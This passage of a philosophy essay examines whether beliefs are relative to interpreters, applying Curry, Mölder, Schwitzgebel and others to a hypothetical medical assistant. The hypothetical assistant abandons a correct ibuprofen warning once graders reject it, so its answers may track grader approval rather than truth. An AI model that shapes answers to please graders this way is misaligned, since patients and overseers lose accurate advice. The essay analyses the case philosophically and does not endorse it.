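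Armstrong and Mindermann prove these results for any programming language that can express such operations briefly. They also argue, without proof, that the pair we would find reasonable for a human being is much more complicated than the strange ones. It would have to specify, for instance, exactly how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine. Even if this conjecture is false, we cannot use simplicity to distinguish an agent's aims from their opposites.

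One reply is to choose a language in which the reasonable pair has a very short name. The reasonable pair is then simplest only because we chose that language, and somebody else could choose one that favors another pair. Measuring running time as well as length doesn't help, because we can write the strange pairs so that they run almost as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complicated doesn't help either. That excludes the indifferent and greedy pairs, but we could use one of them in some situations and the other in the rest, and so spread the complexity between planner and reward.

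A better reply is to look at how the agent reaches its decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who stays in a hand of poker against Bob. She may want his money and think her cards are better, or she may want to please him by losing and think, from his confident play, that his are better. A program that estimates her chances from the cards and stays in when they are good supports the first explanation, while one that estimates them from Bob's behaviour and stays in when they are bad supports the second. But this works only if we know that the quantities in the program stand for what their names suggest. The doctor and the auditor have the same problem when they label the assistant's features.

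Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and how rational they are, and that observation alone cannot supply them. Lewis's constraints are such assumptions, and they handle the strange pairs quite well. The reversed pair fails the principle of fit because its behaviour does not serve its desires. The greedy pair satisfies fit but fails humanity, since a basic desire to write exactly those words is hardly more intelligible than a craving for mud. The indifferent pair satisfies fit trivially, because an agent with no desires loses nothing by any action, but humanity excludes it too. The theorem therefore shows that Lewis needs something like the principles of humanity, and that simplicity could not replace them, but it does not refute him.

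It is less clear that everyone shares the assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite one study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people disagreed about which choice was rational and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. They infer that how an interpreter divides someone's behaviour into aims and mistakes also reflects the interpreter's own culture and history. This supports relativism where interpreters differ over the details of a bias. It gives much less support to relativism about the reversed pair, which hardly any interpreter would take seriously. T and G fall between these cases. Both describe a fairly rational system with intelligible aims, so the assumptions that people clearly share may not decide between them.

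### Natural for whom?

Lewis meant naturalness to be absolute. On his view, fundamental physics is our best guide to the perfectly natural properties, and how natural kidneys are doesn't depend on whether anyone thinks about them. If he is right, the doctor and the auditor cannot each have their own measure of naturalness, which removes one possible source of relativity. But Williams doubts that anyone can define ordinary things like shoes and string in terms of microphysics. He considers allowing biology and other sciences their own perfectly natural properties, which would make kidneys much easier to define. If psychology had its own too, however, belief might be one of them, and naturalness could no longer help explain belief in more basic terms.

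Williams also considers measuring definitions in an ordinary language, which he calls parochial eligibility. If each interpreter uses the language that suits her, the result is still relativism, because the doctor and the auditor will each find their own interpretation's contents more eligible, just as each could describe the assistant more briefly in their own terms. Requiring everyone to use English would remove the disagreement, but the choice would be arbitrary, since French or Mandarin would work as well. It would also give wrong results. If French speakers applied "vert" to slightly bluer shades than English speakers call "green", the theory would probably still imply that "vert" meant green, because English has a word for green and none for the bluer range.

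The problem is worse for minds unlike ours. Williams imagines the Ectoplasmians, who live among things for which we have no words. They could presumably think and talk about their surroundings, but a standard based on English would count the contents of their ordinary thoughts and speech as highly unnatural. A language model could be in a similar position, even though it learned from human writing. Perhaps the assistant sorts answers by some unnamed feature of text that is usually present when an answer is true and matches the textbook. T and G would then both be wrong, and a standard that favoured human concepts would make the mistake hard to detect. If the doctor and the auditor agreed on how to interpret such a system, it might be only because they speak the same language.

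The remaining option is to measure what is natural for the model. Weatherson suggests that epistemic naturalness might depend on how human beings in fact generalise. Someone could extend this to networks and count a property as natural for a network if the network generalises easily in terms of it. The company could test this by training two copies of the assistant a little further on questions that the textbook gets wrong. It would reward one copy for true answers and the other for the textbook's, then count how many examples each needed before giving the same kind of answer to new questions. If the first needed 20 examples and the second 500, truth would be more natural for this assistant than agreement with the textbook.

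This makes naturalness relative to the system that has the beliefs, whereas the objection concerns relativity to the interpreter. The test gives the same result whoever runs it. It also allows for alien contents, because the network may generalise easily in ways that people find strange. But the test measures what a copy of the assistant can easily learn, and the original might find truth easy to learn and still have beliefs only about graders. The doctor and the auditor would have to agree on how much weight to give ease of learning relative to the other principles of humanity, and a measure of naturalness cannot determine that weight.

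## Accepting that belief is relative to the interpreter

Since none of the realist replies settles every dispute between the doctor and the auditor, an interpretationist could stop looking for a neutral standard and accept relativism. Curry willingly accepts it and thinks it makes interpretationism a better account of how people actually attribute beliefs.

### The priest and the deacon

Curry builds his case on the parishioner who questions the resurrection in Bible study but professes her faith at mass. He stipulates that the priest and the deacon agree about how she thinks, feels, acts and is disposed to react, including when she genuflects wholeheartedly and when she raises a sceptical eyebrow at a reading from the gospels. Missing evidence about her therefore can't explain why they disagree about whether she believes in the resurrection.

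On Curry's account, the priest and the deacon each have a model of belief, a pattern of acting, reacting, thinking and feeling that they associate with believing in the resurrection. Someone has a belief relative to an interpreter if her dispositions match that interpreter's model closely enough. The parishioner matches the priest's model but not the deacon's, which requires her to accept what her pastors teach. What each man says about her belief is therefore true relative to his own model. The parishioner may have a third model. She also has evidence about her passing thoughts and feelings that other people lack, but Curry does not think this makes her model the only correct one.

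The two men could set their general models aside and describe her in detail. Curry thinks they might then agree that she has a sceptical but reverent attitude to the resurrection. They would still disagree about whether that attitude counts as believing in it.

### Colour and the black bear

Curry compares belief with colour. Suppose a person and a black bear look at a raspberry in many lights and from many angles, and it always looks dull red to the person and more vivid to the bear. Curry sees no standard by which either has misperceived it. On his view, the berry is dull relative to human eyesight and vivid relative to the bear's, and both facts are open to investigation. The bear's eyesight may be more useful for spotting the berry among the leaves, but that does not make it more accurate. Similarly, the priest's model of belief might be more useful for counselling the parishioner even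 if the deacon has made no mistake about her.

Davidson and Dennett hold that the most intelligible or most predictive interpretation determines what someone believes. Curry replies that such standards may determine which models interpreters ought to use, but whether an attribution is true depends on the model the interpreter does use. He adds that if such standards were part of what belief is, belief would be relative to the purpose of an attribution as well as to the interpreter, since different purposes call for different standards.

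The comparison depends on a disputed view of colour. On Wright's account, observers with normal human eyesight set the standard, so how the berry looks to a bear does not affect whether it is red. The relativist needs a reason to think that belief has no such standard interpreter.

### How much people's models of belief vary

The evidence for variation is meant to provide that reason. Curry reports that the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Chris Frith conclude from studies of how adults teach children about minds that culture strongly affects how people understand belief. People in collectivist cultures are less likely than people in individualist ones to attribute abnormal beliefs to their compatriots. People whose culture has few words for mental states seem to use coarser models of belief.

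Interpreters within a culture differ too. Spaulding cites the case of Eric Garner, who died after a New York police officer put him in a chokehold, as an example of deep disagreement despite shared evidence. She argues that people from different social backgrounds differ in predictable ways, and that people with different goals take in different information and process it differently.

This last finding is awkward for Curry, because people who take in different information may be disagreeing about how someone behaves and not about what belief is. His own example rules this out by stipulating that the priest and the deacon agree about the parishioner's dispositions. The studies he reports don't isolate such cases, so they make it plausible that models of belief vary, but not that they would still vary among people who fully agreed about how a person thinks, feels and acts.

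### How interpreters can still be wrong

In *Interpretivism without judgement-dependence*, Curry answers a dilemma that Poslajko draws from Byrne. If an ideal interpreter's judgements determine what people believe, the theory no longer reflects how real people interpret one another. If actual interpreters' judgements determine it, nobody can attribute a belief wrongly, because judging that someone has a belief makes it true.

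One escape is to find a standard that ordinary people can meet but often miss. Mölder, in *Belief*, holds that people have the mental states that are "canonically ascribable" to them. An ascription is canonical if it combines the available information coherently and would not need revision if somebody made it. Jackman (2017), in *Interpretivism and “Canonical” Ascriptions*, quotes the four sources of information that Mölder listed in an earlier book: the subject's other ascribable mental states, behaviour, and personal background (including language), and whatever in the environment affects the subject. A community's interpretive practices determine when an ascription needs revision.

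Mölder rejected an ideal interpreter because nobody could match her, which he thought would make all our attributions mistaken. Jackman points out that this does not follow, because an attribution can agree with the ideal interpreter's even if the person making it has worse grounds for it. But Jackman still prefers Mölder's standard, because there may be no single most coherent interpretation for an ideal interpreter to find.

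Curry asks which community sets the standard. It could be the congregation, the diocese, Western culture or everyone who interprets minds. For the medical assistant, it could be doctors, who may take fluent medical advice at face value, or people who audit AI systems and look first at what training rewarded. If each community is right by its own standard, then belief is relative to communities. Mölder avoids this relativity by allowing a subject to have every mental state that any acceptable ascription includes. If T and G are both acceptable, the assistant has the beliefs that each of them attributes, so the auditor's interpretation could be acceptable and still omit beliefs the assistant has.

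Curry escapes the dilemma by making belief depend on an interpreter's model of belief rather than on her judgement. In his example, George pretends to be an ethical vegetarian to impress his new boss, Nadia. He denounces factory farming and refuses meat in front of her, so she concludes that he believes eating meat is wrong. On Nadia's model, someone with that belief avoids meat even when he is alone and is sincere when he criticises factory farming. Neither is true of George, so he lacks the belief relative to her model, and her judgement is false even if nobody ever finds him out.

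Under relativism, an interpreter can be wrong about whether someone fits a model, but the model itself can't be false. If Nadia thought that declining a burger in company was enough to count as believing that eating meat is wrong, Curry could call her model unhelpful, but he would have to accept her attribution of that belief.

### Boulders and beliefs

Poslajko also objects that interpretation no longer has a role in Mölder's theory. Both philosophers accept that beliefs exist in an undemanding sense, in which a kind of thing exists if something meets the conditions for applying the word for it. Boulders, which are rocks more than 25.6 centimetres across, exist in this sense too, and nobody thinks interpretation makes them boulders.

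In his reply, Mölder distinguishes between setting the conditions for applying a word and meeting those conditions. People chose the minimum size for a boulder, and anyone can then use a tape measure to check whether a rock is one. But someone who has mastered the word "belief" still has to combine varied evidence in each case, a skill that can't be reduced to a set of rules. Poslajko also doubts that a merely possible interpretation could constitute a belief. Mölder answers that having a belief is just being describable in a certain way under the right conditions, so a possible interpretation is enough.

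The first answer is weak on its own. A radiologist may need a skill she can't put into rules to find a tumour on a scan, but whether the patient has a tumour doesn't depend on her skill. Mölder has to rely on the second answer, which realists will reject because they think there is more to having a belief than being describable as having one. Curry's theory makes having a belief more like being a boulder, which depends on the minimum size we choose. Once we know Nadia's model, whether George fits it is mostly a factual question, but each interpreter may have a different model.

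### Two verdicts on the medical assistant

Suppose the doctor counts an assistant as believing whatever it reliably asserts and uses in its advice. The auditor also requires the assistant to keep asserting it even when graders would no longer reward doing so. They run three tests together, 100 times each, and agree that an assistant must succeed in at least 90 runs to pass a test. The figures are invented.

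| Test | Passes out of 100 | Does the doctor require it? | Does the auditor require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It warns patients who ask whether ibuprofen can harm the kidneys | 97 | Yes | Yes |
| It advises a patient with one kidney against ibuprofen | 94 | Yes | Yes |
| It still gives the warning after learning that graders now reject it | 8 | No | Yes |
| Does it believe that ibuprofen can harm the kidneys? | | It does | It does not |

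On Curry's view, both conclusions are true, each relative to a model of belief. Either interpreter could still have been wrong. If the doctor had skipped the second test and the assistant would have failed it, her attribution would have been false by her own model, as Nadia's was. Curry also thinks that we understand the parishioner better by considering both models, since most people either believe on both or disbelieve on both. Considering both also helps us understand the assistant better, because one that passed all three tests would differ from this one in a way that patients have reason to care about, and the doctor's model alone would not show that difference.

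Curry can handle this dispute more easily than one in which two interpreters share a definition of belief but weigh charity and simplicity differently. In the harder case, he can treat the weights as part of each interpreter's model, since he allows interpreters to differ over how close a match has to be and in what respects. But then interpreters who use different weights always have different models of belief, which makes it harder to say that they are answering the same question.

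### Do they disagree at all?

If the doctor and the auditor use different models of belief, perhaps they mean different things by "belief" and so do not disagree. Curry cannot reply that one affirms and the other denies a single proposition whose truth depends on who assesses it, because he says his relativism is not of that kind.

He replies that models of belief overlap so much that people seldom talk past each other. The priest and the deacon agree about most of what the parishioner believes, and about whether most other parishioners believe in the resurrection. Both models also concern the same general thing, taking the world to be a certain way. Similarly, two people can share the concept of a tall man although one draws the line at 180 centimetres and the other at 185.

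Curry adds that the disagreement has practical consequences. The deacon would try to give the parishioner a belief he thinks she lacks, while the priest would try to strengthen one he thinks she has. But if they agree about all her dispositions, they also agree about how she would respond to either approach. Any difference in their counsel must then come from what they want for her, which is a real disagreement about the aims of pastoral care but not about her present state of mind.

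Curry compares the case to a debate about whether race is real, in which philosophers may agree on the empirical facts but answer differently because they define race differently. He treats the choice of definition as a separate, practical question. He concedes much of the objection by making this comparison, because it leaves the doctor and the auditor only the practical question of which model the company should use when it tells patients what the assistant believes. The auditor's model has the advantage of not crediting the assistant with a belief that disappears when the graders change their minds.

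### Interpreters who need interpreters

The doctor has beliefs too, including beliefs about the assistant. On Curry's view, she has them relative to somebody's model of belief. If that model consisted of further beliefs, those beliefs would need another interpreter, and so on without end.

The relativist's best answer uses Curry's distinction between attitudes of belief and cognitive states of belief. Attitudes are what people attribute to each other in everyday life. Cognitive states are the working parts that some cognitive scientists posit to explain how a mind functions, and whether someone has one does not depend on the interpreter. Curry takes no position on whether they exist. The doctor's model of belief could be a settled way of sorting the systems she meets into those that believe something and those that do not, rather than a belief of either kind. The regress would then stop at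 her model, even though what she believes about the assistant would still be relative to whoever interprets her.

For this to work, something has to determine which model the doctor has. She has judged only a limited number of systems, and her past judgements may fit several models equally well, including one that requires a belief to survive the graders' disapproval. The relativist can answer that how she would sort new cases determines which model she has. A realist will then ask why what the assistant would do can't determine what it believes in the same way. Unless the relativist can point to a difference between the two cases, the regress returns. The relativist might reply that sorting is a simpler capacity than believing, but that difference may be small if a model of belief has to specify what a belief is about.

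Curry discusses a similar problem about evolution. Critics object that our ancestors must have had beliefs before any of them could interpret the others. He replies that we use our own models of belief when we imagine those ancestors as believers. If we set those models aside, we can imagine that they had only dispositions, and that some patterns of dispositions became beliefs once people began to interpret each other.

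### What the belief explains

An explanation by belief seems to lose its point if it can be true for the doctor and false for the auditor. Relativists can reply that such explanations don't have to name an inner cause. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, points out that we also say a glass broke because it was fragile. Mölder thinks that beliefs don't produce behaviour but can still be causally relevant to it, because a successful explanation by belief indicates that some process in the brain produced the behaviour. When the doctor says that the assistant warned the patient because of what it believes, she is placing the warning in a wider pattern and implying that something in the network produces that pattern. The auditor can accept all of this and deny only that the pattern amounts to a belief.

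So the explanation still works, but the part that varies between interpreters adds little to it. In the colour case, a raspberry's vividness relative to the bear helps explain why the bear finds it, and the bear is the creature whose behaviour we are explaining. Similarly, a belief that the assistant has relative to the doctor might explain why the doctor trusts the assistant. But we wanted to explain what the assistant did, and it would have done the same if the doctor had used another model.

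### Whether anything goes

Curry imagines a priest who models people as believing in the resurrection if and only if they support the Alabama Crimson Tide college football team, refrain from laughing when his toupee is crooked, and so on. If every model were as good as any other, a polite Alabama fan who had never heard of the resurrection could still believe in it relative to this priest.

Curry answers that people do not have such models. Almost everyone has a model of what it is to take the world to be some way, and beliefs exist relative to these models. A model shaped mostly by etiquette would be useless for predicting or explaining what people do, and anyone who used it would be under pressure to change it. Interpreters also cannot make a false judgement true by changing their models later. If Nadia lowers her standards so that George now counts as believing that eating meat is wrong,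 her earlier judgement remains false by the model she had at the time.

It is unclear how much the first part of this answer rules out. If people just happen not to use the toupee model, a priest who did use it would not be mistaken. If it isn't a model of belief at all, then every interpreter's model has to meet at least one condition, and realists can look for more. Curry needs this condition, since otherwise he could not distinguish belief from comradeship. He can accept it and remain a relativist about the medical assistant, because the doctor's model and the auditor's both meet it. But he would then have to admit that some facts about belief hold for everyone, such as that supporting a football team is not a way of believing in the resurrection.

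### Social pressure and artificial believers

The teaching, imitation and social pressure that give people similar models of belief also give them similar beliefs. The philosopher Tad Zawidzki calls this process mindshaping. If adults expect a child to act on what she says she believes, she learns to behave in ways that fit their model of a believer.

Curry makes this point about humans, and extending it to AI is an inference. Post-training resembles social pressure in some respects, since people reward a model for answering as they think a knowledgeable and consistent speaker would. But graders put pressure only on what the assistant writes, whereas friends and colleagues also notice what a person does. The pressure also doesn't favour T over G, because an assistant shaped by graders will probably sound like someone with beliefs about kidneys whether it has them or has beliefs only about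 graders.

Agreement among interpreters is also less assured for AI systems than for people. Curry expects the priest and the deacon to differ only in unusual cases. But an AI system may combine dispositions that rarely occur together in a person, such as giving expert advice for hours and abandoning it after one remark about graders. If so, cases that are unusual among people could be common among AI systems, and different models of belief would conflict more often.

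New habits of attributing belief could form quickly, though. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, reports that Jacobs and colleagues found people credited language models with more agency after as few as three exposures to their output. Millions of people also talk to the same few systems, whose makers can train them to say that they have beliefs or that they don't. This could produce wide agreement about what the systems believe. On Curry's view, these attributions would be true relative to the models of belief that people had come to share, even if a company had encouraged those models for commercial reasons. The relativist could criticise the company for spreading a bad model of belief but couldn't call that model false.

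### A looser standard, a shared core or a new vocabulary

Schwitzgebel draws on similar ideas to Curry's but doesn't emphasise relativism. He is a superficialist about belief, which means he thinks it depends on facts near the surface, including behaviour and conscious experience, rather than on the brain's structure or a network's design. Because nobody knows whether AI systems will have conscious experiences, he introduces "belief*", which leaves consciousness out. Roughly, a language model has the belief* that p if it consistently states p when asked, relies on p in other answers, rarely denies p or claims ignorance, draws obvious conclusions from p when they matter, and continues to do so unless it encounters evidence against p.

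In March 2025, Schwitzgebel judged that language models did not generally meet these conditions, though they did well on common knowledge such as the capital of France. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it answered iron and then cobalt in the same reply. He recommends attributing belief* whenever the attribution is good enough for the purposes at hand, and thinks interpretationists such as Curry should do the same.

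The medical assistant meets most of the conditions for the belief* that ibuprofen can harm the kidneys, but the last one is in dispute. If the graders' rejection is evidence against the warning, a system with this belief* would drop the warning. If it is not, the assistant's belief* is too unstable to count. Schwitzgebel can treat this as a borderline case for everyone, without calling the belief* present for the doctor and absent for the auditor. He could likewise say that the parishioner partly believes in the resurrection. That description fits the facts on which the priest and the deacon agree at least as well as Curry's does, and both men can accept it.

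Leighton's *Do LLMs Speak?* considers a parallel dispute about whether language models take part in language. Some theories of meaning require a speaker to have certain intentions, others causal links to the things spoken about, and others functions of the kind that evolution produces, so whether a model's words are about the world depends on the theory. But Leighton thinks all sides can agree on a core of abilities, such as recovering from misunderstandings. For example, a model asked what Paris is known for mentions the Eiffel Tower. When the user explains that he meant Paris, Texas, the model apologises and describes the right town. Leighton would ask in what sense and for which purposes models take part in language, and he calls the result "reconciliation, not relativism".

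Someone could extend this approach to belief by recording the assistant's three test results as the shared core and treating the auditor's extra requirement as optional. The company could then adopt the requirement where it serves a purpose, such as warning patients that the assistant's advice may change with its graders. This would give the company everything it needs from Curry's two verdicts without claiming that both are true. But Leighton treats it as agreed that language models have no beliefs, and interpretationists dispute this. Even the shared core may therefore be harder to agree on than he suggests.

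DeVita would stop using psychological words for AI systems. He argues that philosophers and scientists disagree about what words like "belief" and "desire" mean even for people, and that using them for AI suggests that it has states like ours. He thinks Chalmers's quasi-beliefs are a poor substitute, because they describe behaviour and may miss what is distinctive about the system's own states. In 2026 he proposed "cognitive graphs" as a replacement for psychological words. A K-state, his counterpart of knowledge, links a query to the system's store of information and then to a correct output. A B-state adds a degree of certainty between 0 and 1. A D-state, his counterpart of desire, adds a ranking of the possible outputs relative to some goal, and the system returns the top-ranked one.

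The proposal avoids arguments about the word "belief", but T and G also give different accounts of how the assistant selects its answers. In DeVita's terms, T implies an ordering that puts true answers first, while G implies one that starts with the answers graders accept. DeVita hopes that experiments will connect his graphs to what happens inside real systems, and such evidence might show which ordering the assistant uses. But on his account, a system has one of these states only if it is "interpretable as handling queries and information" in roughly the right way. The doctor and the auditor could therefore adopt his vocabulary, draw different graphs of the same assistant and still need a reason to prefer one graph.
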